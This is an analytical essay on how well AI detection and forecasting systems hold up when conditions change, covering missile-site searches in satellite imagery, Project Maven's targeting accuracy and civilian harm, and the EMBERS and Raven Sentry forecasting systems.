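The combination works because something that looks like a missile site from a distance often has no launch pads or launchers up close. The second step kept all of the real sites and about one in nine of the false alarms, so by Bayes' rule it multiplied the odds that a candidate was real by almost nine.

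The last row has the best F1 score, which combines recall and precision in one number. F1 is a poor way to choose between these systems, because moving from the second row to the third saves a reviewer only 29 candidates, or about half a minute at the novices' speed, and misses a missile site. That trade would make sense only if an agency were searching an enormous area.

The results may also be too optimistic. Cannaday and colleagues sensibly trained the combinations on sites outside the search area, but they tested more than 200 of them on the same 16 sites and reported those that did best. Even without that selection, finding all 16 is compatible with a true recall as low as 79%.

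Sorting the candidates is less risky than deleting them, because a site with a low score stays on the list. When the researchers used the detected parts to rank the 354 candidates, the average position of a real site improved from 63rd to 16th. A perfect ranking would have given an average of 8.5. A reviewer can work down such a list for as long as time allows, much as RAND recommends.

### Older training images and later years

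Neither Missouri study compared images from different years or seasons, so they don't show how quickly such a network becomes outdated. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for machine learning on changed data, provides evidence from a more general set of satellite images, a version of the Functional Map of the World. Each image shows one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. The networks train on images from before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 onwards. Their score is their accuracy in whichever of five world regions they do worst.

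Networks trained only on the older images had 32.3% accuracy on later images. Accuracy rose to 48.6% when the researchers included some of the later images in training. Both figures come from later images, so the gap of 16 percentage points is due to outdated training material rather than newer images being harder to classify.

That loss is for the region with the worst results, not the worldwide average. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), that region is usually Africa, which has fewer training images than any region except Oceania. The score therefore reflects both the effect of time and a shortage of training images from one region. An intelligence service may face the same combination when a crisis begins in a country it has seldom photographed.

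The benchmark also tested three training methods for making networks more robust. CORAL trains the network to represent images from different regions and years similarly, IRM favors features that have the same meaning in every group of images, and Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the largest errors. They scored 31.7%, 30.0% and 30.8%, all slightly below ordinary training. Repeated runs of the same method differed by about one point, so the methods may have done no harm, but they did not recover the 16 points.

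Two features of the benchmark limit its use to an intelligence service. Its creators chose data sets on which accuracy fell sharply and left out others where real changes had made little difference. The test also involves classifying the kind of place an image shows, whereas an algorithm searching for missile sites must reject millions of images that show nothing of interest. A loss of 16 points in this test could correspond to a large or a small change in recall or in the false positive rate.

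The figures also come from 2020 networks, and a current model could lose more or less accuracy. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) fine-tuned four versions of CLIP, a large model trained on captioned pictures, on the same collection of satellite images. It reports that a new training method consistently improved accuracy across places and years. However, it says the test withheld entire countries, which differs from the benchmark's own description, so its results are hard to compare with the 32.3%.

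*Accuracy on the Line* reports a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy on changed data. If a larger model is more accurate than a smaller one on old satellite images, this correlation gives some reason to expect it to be more accurate on new ones too. It gives no reason to expect the larger model's accuracy to drop less, because that model can be more accurate on both sets of images and still lose as much accuracy as the smaller one.

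### Changes of country and camera

Before the search in the first Missouri study, the researchers trained a network on 2,209 missile sites from around the world. In cross-validation it averaged 96.4% accuracy, compared with 98.2% for the network trained only on Chinese sites, although the Chinese set was less than one-twentieth the size. Marcum and colleagues suggest building separate networks for countries or regions where sites look different.

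Each network's test images came from its own collection. Chinese sites resemble one another more than sites worldwide do, so the Chinese network had an easier test, and the comparison doesn't show that it was better at finding Chinese sites. A network that specialises in one country's current designs may also lose more accuracy if that country changes them.

To test the effect of a change in sensor, the researchers ran networks trained on colour images on black-and-white versions of the same pictures. The average accuracy of ResNet-101 fell only from 96.6% to 96.1%, and they concluded that colour added little. But the false positive rate rose from 1.2% to 2.9%, which a slight rise in recall partly offset in the average. In a search of millions of windows, that would more than double the number of false alarms.

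Adding black-and-white images to the training set brought the rate back down to 1.4%. This remedy is simple when engineers know in advance how the images will change. But a real change of camera would also affect sharpness, viewing angle and contrast, and converting colour pictures to grey does not reproduce those effects.

### A harbour camera from winter to summer

Seasons affect thermal cameras even more directly, because these cameras record heat. People may appear brighter than the ground in one season and darker in another. In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) studied this effect with a fixed camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. They collected weather records and 298 hours of video between May 2020 and May 2021, with the video covering January to August.

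Researchers trained six models on images from February, when the average temperature was about −0.5°C, and tested them on images from January, April and August. January was about as cold as February, while August averaged 17°C. Two of the models detected objects such as people. The other four learned what normal images looked like, by compressing and reconstructing an image or by predicting the next frame of a video. A large error from one of these four models suggests something unusual has happened.

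For the three models that reconstructed images, the error grew as the test images became less like those from February. A threshold set in winter would therefore begin to flag ordinary summer scenes. The model that predicted the next frame from the previous four remained stable, probably because those frames gave it a recent example of how the harbour looks in that season.

Temperature and humidity were most strongly related to performance, followed by whether it was day or night and how much activity was in the scene. Rain and wind made little difference. Training on images from all of February rather than just its coldest day kept reconstruction errors lower in every season. This suggests that engineers should collect examples across the range of temperatures they expect, even if that means fewer images from each day.

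The researchers also tried detecting when the data had drifted, collecting new images from those times and retraining the models. Later performance improved by an average of 25%. That average covers models with different tasks and error measures, so it cannot be used to calculate how many more people the camera would detect. The results also come from one camera in one harbour, where temperature changes together with daylight and human activity.

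Later work has extended the recordings. *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* used almost a full year of video for an object detection competition, and *LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor dataset with detailed weather data for each clip. Before installing a new detector, developers can use these collections to test it on a season absent from its training data.

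### Known sites as permanent test targets

An agency that searches for missile sites has an advantage over one that looks for couriers, because a confirmed site usually remains visible for years and each new image of it can be used to test recall again. If the network found a site in summer but misses it under snow, the agency knows that something has gone wrong without first finding a new site.

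This test is imprecise because it uses only 16 known sites. A fall from 15 detections to 12 could easily result from a few poor images. Using all 108 Chinese sites in the Missouri collection would give a steadier figure, but the network was trained on most of them and may detect them more readily than sites it was not trained on.

For false alarms, the length of the queue in each block is a far better monitor than another laboratory test. If a new season doubled the false positive rate from 0.046% to 0.092%, a test on 376 harmless images would most likely find no false alarms before or after the change, but in the full search the network would flag about 9,000 more windows.

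Known sites show the effects of weather and cameras, but not what happens when an army builds a new type of site or hides an existing one. Voutaz suggests that synthetic images may help with such changes. Engineers could, for example, add artificial snow or netting to pictures of real sites, but they would have to guess at the opponent's camouflage, as with any planted target.

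## Project Maven and the detection of military targets

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in April 2017 to search drone video automatically. The cars and people in this video, unlike a missile site, may be out of sight a minute later. The project has since produced the Maven Smart System, software that US forces now use to find, select and strike many of their targets. Published figures for Maven's accuracy range from under 10% to about 80%, and none comes with a false positive rate.

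### Eighty years of video in one year

US drones sent back more than 327,000 hours of video in 2011. By 2017, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, may have been collecting about 700,000 hours a year, or about eighty years of footage. Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, cite both estimates in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They also write that a senior Pentagon official visiting Baghdad in 2016 asked who was analysing the video from small drones and learned that nobody was.

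Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the new project, said hiring more analysts would not solve this (Government Executive, *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission*, 2017). His team of 12 adapted commercial image-recognition software instead.

The first algorithms looked for people, vehicles and types of building. They drew a box around each object in the video, labelled it and followed it as it moved. A Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then calculated the object's coordinates and placed it on a map, which analysts had previously done by hand.

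An analyst still had to decide whether the label was right and whether the object mattered. If the algorithm draws a box around a farmer's car and labels it "vehicle", the detection is correct, but the car is not a military target.

### Six updates in eight days

In December 2017 the team took its software to an undisclosed base in the Middle East and ran it on video from ScanEagle, a small drone. A few days into the trial, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the figure was around 80% just over a week after the start. The team had updated the algorithm six times in about eight days.

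The developers had trained the algorithm on thousands of hours of older drone video, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals missing from some of that video. This was virtual drift, because the surroundings looked different but what counted as a person had not changed. Shanahan considered the first five days at a new location especially important for adjusting the software.

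The updates halved the error rate by the project's own count, but Government Executive does not explain how the team measured it. The 80% accuracy came after a week of tuning at one base, so it applies only to that base, and the team would have had to start tuning again elsewhere.

Other accounts of the early software are less favourable. Shultz and Clarke report that its detections were around 50% accurate, with many false detections, and that it had difficulty telling men, women and children apart. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist, interviewed people who had worked on the project for her 2026 book *Project Maven*. In a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) relates that special forces in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. They later got some use out of it with a contractor's help. During one raid, an algorithm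 spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human observers had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

Accuracy also fell when models were used in a new country. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, gives success rates of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle rather than dusty yellow ground. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of a later investigation by The Intercept, repeats the book's figures for the first models in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, where detection accuracy was below 30% and sometimes below 10%.

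### Sixty per cent of what?

The best-known comparison of Maven with people comes from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army force that had tested Maven most thoroughly, correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, and about 30% on a snowy day.

In 2026, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* still cited the 60% accuracy figure from 2024. Current accuracy may well be higher. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the system has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer figure.

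None of these reports defines "accuracy", and the word could mean at least three things. Suppose software divides a satellite image into 100,000 squares, 50 of which contain a tank.

| What the 60% measures | Tanks found | Tanks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 30 | 20 | 10 if the false positive rate is 0.01%, 1,000 if it is 1% |
| Precision | unknown | unknown | 2 for every 3 tanks found |
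| Naming vehicles that testers have already located | unknown | unknown | unknown |

If the 60% is recall, the published figure doesn't show whether an analyst would have to remove 10 false alarms or 1,000. Under the third meaning, the test never included empty ground, where most false alarms occur. The figure shows how much of the output an analyst would have to remove only under the second meaning, and even then it doesn't show how many tanks were missed.

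The effect of snow also depends on the definition of accuracy. If precision fell from 60% to 30%, analysts would see seven false alarms for every three tanks correctly detected, instead of two. If recall fell by the same amount, Maven would miss 35 of the 50 tanks instead of 20, and missed tanks are much harder to notice than false alarms.

The comparison with soldiers has a similar gap, because the published accounts do not specify whether soldiers and software were tested on the same images or how long the soldiers had. If both figures are recall and the errors are independent, soldiers who check only what Maven flags would find 84% of 60%, or about half of the tanks. They would find more tanks by examining every image themselves, but no army has enough people to do that. CSIS cites the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, who said in 2022 that one analyst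 would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

Opponents also hide their equipment. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. His drones are not part of Maven, but this is one of the few public estimates that clearly refers to recall.

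### How a correction reaches the developers

In 2017, analysts corrected the software when it mislabelled an object, and engineers at the base used these corrections to improve it. Shultz and Clarke report that early attempts to retrain algorithms at remote bases had many shortcomings. The algorithms also fitted badly into the older systems that soldiers used to watch video.

Larger updates needed more data, which the military kept in many separate archives. Maven's engineers bought hard drives and mailed them to units in the field. The units filled the drives with their best video and sent them to Special Operations Command in Tampa, Florida, where staff copied the video and picked out useful parts. Others labelled the objects in the video before it went to a laboratory on a drive. At any time, 50 or more drives were in circulation. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images,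 according to *Point, click, destroy*.

Project Maven's developers also changed. Google, an early partner, let its contract end in 2019 after its employees protested. Kraus writes that another company then maintained Google's algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. An unmaintained algorithm keeps running on new video while conditions change.

The 18th Airborne Corps made updates more regular as it developed the Maven Smart System, from 2020, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which companies changed their software, soldiers tried it in an exercise and the companies used the feedback for the next version. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had once noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had consulted the developers, who quickly improved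 its performance in different weather.

This is a clear example of users noticing drift and getting it repaired, though Probasco gives no figures for the loss or the recovery. The soldiers had the advantage of working in an exercise. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes one held in the summer of 2020, in which the software suggested a decommissioned tank in satellite images as a target and soldiers confirmed that it was right. Organisers who set out the targets know how many the software should find. Nobody knows that number in a war, and analysts are also less likely to notice what Maven misses because its purpose is to spare them from watching all the video.

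The war in Ukraine was a harder test for Maven. From 2022 the corps used it to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest", about 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The algorithms performed poorly in snow and on tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A wrecked tank resembles a working one but is no longer a useful target, so as wrecks accumulated, a tank's shape became less reliable evidence of a target.

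One officer told Manson how he approved the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Either the software was usually right or the officer had largely stopped checking, and a record of his approvals would look the same in both cases. If developers used such approvals as training labels, they would train the next version to repeat the mistakes he had let through.

The Army wants to go faster still. Its leaders hope that a firing unit will use the system to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to fire. The corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell. If they divided the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

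### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, published an investigation into Maven's early use. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived there according to Manson's book.

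| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for more than half of the additional deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average toll per strike. The change in the last row is uncertain because few strikes harmed civilians, about 9 in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. If the underlying rate were the same in both periods, a difference of that size would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

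Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Commanders there no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, and lower-ranking officers could approve strikes. The investigation lists these changes and the greater use of private contractors as other causes. It acknowledges that nobody can establish the role of AI in a large enough sample of strikes, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones used it. The version on Airwars' website, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), adds that the number of strikes Maven supported in Iraq and Syria is still secret.

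According to Kraus's account of the same book, special forces in Somalia disconnected the first version of Maven. If this is right, Maven cannot have influenced strikes there for some part of the second period. The public accounts do not say when the forces began to rely on Maven.

The investigation therefore supports its narrower claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but it does not show that Maven increased that harm. The rise in strikes fits one of Maven's aims, finding more targets. If Maven did lead to more strikes, it could have contributed to more deaths without becoming less accurate. This is an inference from the timing, and looser rules would have had the same effect.

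### The car near Baghdadi's compound

The investigation also describes an attack during the October 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving a farm worker named Barakat home from an olive press. Most US surveillance focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm.

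Barakat told his story to the US radio network NPR in 2019, but Maven's part in it became public only with Manson's book. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation and never released the results.

If these accounts are correct, Maven did what its developers had built it to do by finding a vehicle that people had missed. The mistake was to treat the vehicle's occupants as a threat, which a detector that labels vehicles cannot assess. This detection would count as a success in a test of the algorithm, and improving the algorithm's recall would produce more like it.

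The published accounts establish the order of events but not what the commander saw on the screen, what else he knew about the car or how long he took to decide. They also do not show whether a human observer would have noticed the car a minute later and reported it as hostile.

The military has since acknowledged a civilian death in strikes that Maven supported. In early 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that computer vision had helped identify the targets of recent air strikes in Iraq. According to Airwars, no US official had previously said this about particular strikes. One of the people killed was Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes a letter of condolence that an Air Force general later sent his family. The death may not have resulted from an algorithm's error, since a strike on a correctly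 identified target can also kill a bystander.

### The case that Maven helps

People who worked on Maven argue that better detection saves civilians. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, which did not use Maven, killed ten civilians. One member of the team wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Another told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken a shot he saw US forces fire at their own side in 2011.

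Both claims are plausible in principle, because software can monitor parts of a scene that tired people overlook, as in the case of the man in the bushes in Somalia. But nobody can rerun the Kabul strike with Maven, and the attack near Barisha shows that noticing more does not necessarily protect civilians.

There is better evidence that Maven saves labour. In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people and is widely considered the most efficient in US history. Probasco does not report how many of the targets were correct in either case.

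Shanahan told Breaking Defense about special forces who demanded tools they knew were imperfect so that they could test them and suggest improvements. Software that finds half of the vehicles helps a unit that leaves most of its video unwatched, provided that false alarms don't use up the time it saves.

The military responds to concerns about errors by saying that people make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI sifts the data but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”*. Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, told The Intercept and Airwars that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Their article contains no response from the Pentagon.

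### From detector to targeting system

By 2026 detection was only one part of Maven. CSIS describes a map on which computer vision puts a yellow box on possible targets in live satellite or drone images. A user can confirm the label, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach, order a strike and watch the result without leaving the program. In 2024 Central Command's version used 179 data sources. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense decided to make the system a permanent part of the Pentagon's budget. By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

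Project Maven later supplemented its detectors with language models, which answer questions about the data and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Until 2026, the system relied on Anthropic's Claude for this. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that people's ability to cross-check them was eroding.

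Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* broadcast a comparison by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar. He said that 50 to 100 people had spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war, and that one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks for the 2026 war with Iran. Taken literally, this vendor's claim means that a person working twelve hours every day would have had about five minutes per target.

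### A school in the target database

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts differ slightly.

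The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separated the school from the compound by 2016. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that images from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The US target database still listed the building as a military site.

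In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years but did not update the database. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the Pentagon's investigation.

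The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB, and that in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old.

The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. However, commercial images already showed the wall and the football pitch by early 2019, seven years before the strike. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the staff's images were older than reported or less clear than the commercial ones, or whether people looked at a playground and did not recognise it.

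Several later checks might have caught the error. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts verify the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is still unclear whether Central Command did it. Officials involved in the investigation said the order for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalise targets. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had also cut civilian protection staff and scrapped a database. The remaining civilian protection units never reviewed the school.

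The Pentagon has not released its investigation and says the matter is still under review. Trump said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

### False alarm, old data or lost correction

No published finding shows that an algorithm flagged the school. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified it as a target, and Military Times reported later that month that they had received no official explanation. Former military officials blamed people rather than AI, because people had maintained the outdated data that went into Maven. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Maven may still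 have ranked the site or helped plan the strike, and the full investigation could change this account.

The evidence for outdated data is much stronger. According to early findings reported by CNN, Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The database entry described a building whose use had since changed. This resembles real drift, because the correct label for the same location had changed.

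The data stayed wrong because the correction was lost. Ground truth often arrives late in intelligence, but here an analyst had noticed the change almost seven years before the strike. Retraining a detector would not have helped, because the analyst's remark could only have reached the second system through a link with the first or a person assigned to pass it on.

The officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. They did not describe the AI system as the source of a false alarm. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports Palantir's reply that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both statements are accurate, staff were reassured by the absence of a warning, although nobody had assigned the system to give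 warnings.

Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Some targeting experts also want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps. These checks would search for something rare and raise false alarms of their own. Suppose 5 of 1,000 planned targets are out of date, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly questions 10% of the others. It would flag about 104 targets, of which four or five would be out of date. If each review took 20 minutes, ten analysts could finish the list in about three and a half hours, provided they had access to the notes their colleagues had left in other systems.

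## Forecasting attacks and protests

Forecasting systems warn of future events, such as a riot or an attack on a government building, whereas Maven's detectors look for vehicles already in view. A forecasting system's false alarms should be easier to count, because after a week or two the event has either happened or not.

EMBERS forecast protests in Latin America from November 2012, and an outside organisation scored its warnings every month. In its third year it reached a precision of 87% and a recall of 79%, though the scoring was generous. Raven Sentry warned of insurgent attacks in Afghanistan until the war ended in 2021. An army officer who took part in the project puts its accuracy at about 70% but does not explain how this was measured.

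### Five ways to forecast a protest

A team from universities and companies, mostly at Virginia Tech, built EMBERS for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *‘Beating the News’ with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that ran day and night without human intervention and sent about 40 warnings a day across ten countries, from Mexico to Argentina. Each warning gave the date and city of a protest, the kind of people who would take part, their grievance, whether they would be violent, and a probability.

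EMBERS collected tweets, news, blogs, Facebook event pages, exchange rates and the number of people using Tor, which hides users' identities online. Its software first had to work out which place and date each message referred to. Only about 5% of tweets carried coordinates, and these came mostly from smartphone owners, who tended to be richer than other people, so EMBERS also used place names in the tweets and in users' profiles. It turned expressions such as "tomorrow" into calendar dates.

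Five separate models then produced warnings:

- The planned protest model searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It ignored tweets that users had shared fewer than 20 times.
- The volume-based model counted protest-related words and combined the counts with exchange rates, Tor use and databases of political events.
- Dynamic query expansion started with a few words such as "protest" and "march", found tweets that contained them, added the most distinctive words in those tweets and searched again, until the list stopped changing.
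- The cascades model measured how quickly a topic spread from Twitter users to their followers.
- The baseline model used no current signals. It looked for combinations of place, grievance, group and weekday that had occurred at least twice in three months, and forecast that they would occur again.

Dynamic query expansion can adapt to one kind of drift because its keywords change with the news. In 2014 it picked up Venezuelan protests over a shortage of toilet paper, a cause that a fixed list of keywords would probably have missed.

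### What counted as a correct warning

Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that works for the US government, compiled the ground truth by searching newspapers for reports of protests. The EMBERS team took no part in this.

Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, give a worked example of the scoring. On 3 March 2013 EMBERS forecast that people in education would protest peacefully over employment and wages in the Brazilian city of Curitiba on 10 March. The matching event was a peaceful protest over housing on 8 March in Matinhos, about 85 kilometres away. The warning earned points for four details:

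| Detail | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Group | correct | 1.00 |
| Grievance and violence | two of three parts correct | 0.66 |
| Date | 1 − 2 days / 7 | 0.71 |
| Place | 1 − 84.5 km / 300 | 0.72 |
| Total quality, out of 4 | | 3.09 |

The warning had the wrong town, day and grievance, so it would have been of limited use to a police chief in Matinhos, even though its score of 3 may sound nearly perfect.

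A warning could match any event in the same country within seven days of the predicted date if EMBERS sent the warning before a newspaper reported the event. Software then paired warnings with events, one to one, to get the highest total quality. Precision was the share of warnings paired with an event, and recall was the share of events paired with a warning.

Lead time was measured from the warning to the newspaper report of the protest, not to the protest itself. In the example, it was six days, although the protest took place five days after the warning. Under this rule, even a warning that EMBERS sent after a protest would have counted if it came before the report.

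Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that EMBERS had an overall precision of 69%, a recall of 82% and an average lead time of 8.9 days. The high base rate of protests, hundreds a month across the ten countries, raises these figures. They also depend on how many warnings the system sent. In Brazil every event had a matching warning, but only 45% of the warnings had a matching event, so EMBERS sent about 2.2 warnings per event. In Colombia, where it sent about 0.6 per event, precision was 94% and recall 59%.

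EMBERS is better judged against a simple model that issued warnings at the rate of the previous three months. From September to December 2013, the average quality of EMBERS warnings was between 3.1 and 3.3 each month, compared with about 2.5 for the simple model. When a warning also had to be within 300 kilometres of the event, the advantage shrank from about 0.7 points to 0.5. EMBERS was therefore better at predicting the details of protests. Its developers do not give the simple model's overall precision and recall, so it is unclear how much of the 69% and 82% came from protests being common.

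### Merging duplicates and withholding weak warnings

The five models shared many sources and often forecast the same protest. A fusion and suppression step discarded any warning that had the same place, grievance, group and date as an earlier one. If only the dates differed, by two days or less, it updated the earlier warning.

This step also filled in missing details with whatever had been most common in the past. When a model forecast a protest in an improbable city, the software could replace that city with a nearby one where such protests had been more frequent. This should correct many errors in interpreting place names, but it could also move a correct forecast away from a town that had never had a protest.

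Finally, the software estimated each warning's quality from its record of earlier warnings and automatically withheld those below a threshold before any analyst saw the list. This raised the most common quality score from around 2.25 to around 3.2 but lowered recall. At the strict end of the scale, recall on the team's published curve falls from roughly 80% to 50%, while average quality changes by less than 0.1 points.

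IARPA set targets for each year of the programme. Muthiah and colleagues compare them with the results:

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target, month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 59% | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Average quality | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Average lead time | 3.9 days | 7.5 days | 9.8 days | 7 days |

In the second year, warnings per event dropped from about 1.4 to 0.7. Precision rose and recall fell, as one would expect from stricter suppression. But between the first and third years, precision rose by 28 percentage points with almost no loss of recall, which a change in threshold alone cannot produce. Either the forecasts improved or protests became frequent enough to make matches easier. The higher quality scores suggest that better forecasts were at least part of the reason.

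Analysts disagreed about how many warnings the system should withhold. Some wanted as many as possible and filtered them with their usual methods. Others, who were studying one country or testing a theory about the causes of unrest, preferred a short, reliable list. The team attached an estimate of quality to each warning and let analysts choose their own cut-off. RAND's threshold rule would similarly suggest different cut-offs for people with different amounts of time.

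Analysts could also trace a warning back to the messages behind it and read an automatic summary in English. The published sample forecasts a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014. It lists an accusation by President Nicolás Maduro among the background events but dates it 16 December 2014, ten months after the forecast protest. An analyst who checked the source could easily have corrected the date.

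### Brazil in 2013 and Venezuela in 2014

In June 2013, an increase in Brazilian bus fares from 3 reais to 3.20 set off the country's largest protests in many years. In their preprint, Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote that EMBERS had successfully forecast the "uptick and downtick" of these protests. According to the 2016 paper, however, the system missed the initial rise but forecast the much larger wave that followed and its spread between cities.

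About 68% of the warnings in this period came from the planned protest model. Once the movement had started, organisers announced the next demonstrations on social media and in the press. Many protests took place in cities hosting matches of the Confederations Cup, a football tournament. EMBERS issued a warning for Fortaleza the day before some 5,000 protesters clashed with police near the city's stadium.

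The distinction Muthiah and colleagues draw between planned and spontaneous protests helps explain the initial miss. The cause and date of a planned protest are known in advance, whereas the cause of a spontaneous one may have existed for years without anyone knowing which event will trigger it. Brazilians had long been angry about corruption and poor government, but most fare increases do not lead millions of people to protest.

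EMBERS did better in Venezuela in early 2014. Students in San Cristóbal began protesting after an attempted rape on a campus, and demonstrations against crime, inflation and shortages spread across the country. The system picked up some of the first calls to protest around San Cristóbal. It correctly forecast that students would take part and that the protests would turn violent, and it closely tracked the later rise in the number of protests.

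The team used a statistical test to pick out 13 cases, including both of these crises, in which a country had far more protests in a month than its recent history would suggest. EMBERS consistently forecast more of the events in these cases than the simple model did. In quieter months, such as November 2013, the two performed about equally well.

### Warning of attacks as the troops left

By 2019 the United States and its allies were reducing their forces in Afghanistan, which left them with fewer analysts, informants and surveillance aircraft. *Raven Sentry* (Spahr, 2024), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, describes how the intelligence staff in Kabul tried to compensate with software meant to give at least 48 hours' warning of attacks on district and provincial government centres. Spahr was the intelligence section's chief of staff from July 2019 to July 2020,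 so he writes as a participant, but he left that post three months before the system began operating full-time.

Analysts and engineers trained Raven Sentry on three databases of earlier attacks. They then connected it to 17 commercial sources of geographic data, as well as news reports and other public information. Satellite images proved more useful than social media posts, which were often vague or unreliable.

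Some warning signs came from the insurgents, such as movement along routes they had used before. Others came from possible targets, such as a planned political gathering, or from residents who expected trouble and closed their markets early. The model also took account of conditions that favoured an attack, including temperatures above about 4°C, little moonlight and no rain. Several signs usually had to coincide before the risk passed the warning threshold.

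The team relied on long-lasting patterns. In some cases, insurgents attacked in the same place, at the same time of year and with the same weapons as Afghan fighters had attacked Soviet forces in the 1980s. The concept was unusually stable, which helps explain why 18 years of records were useful for training.

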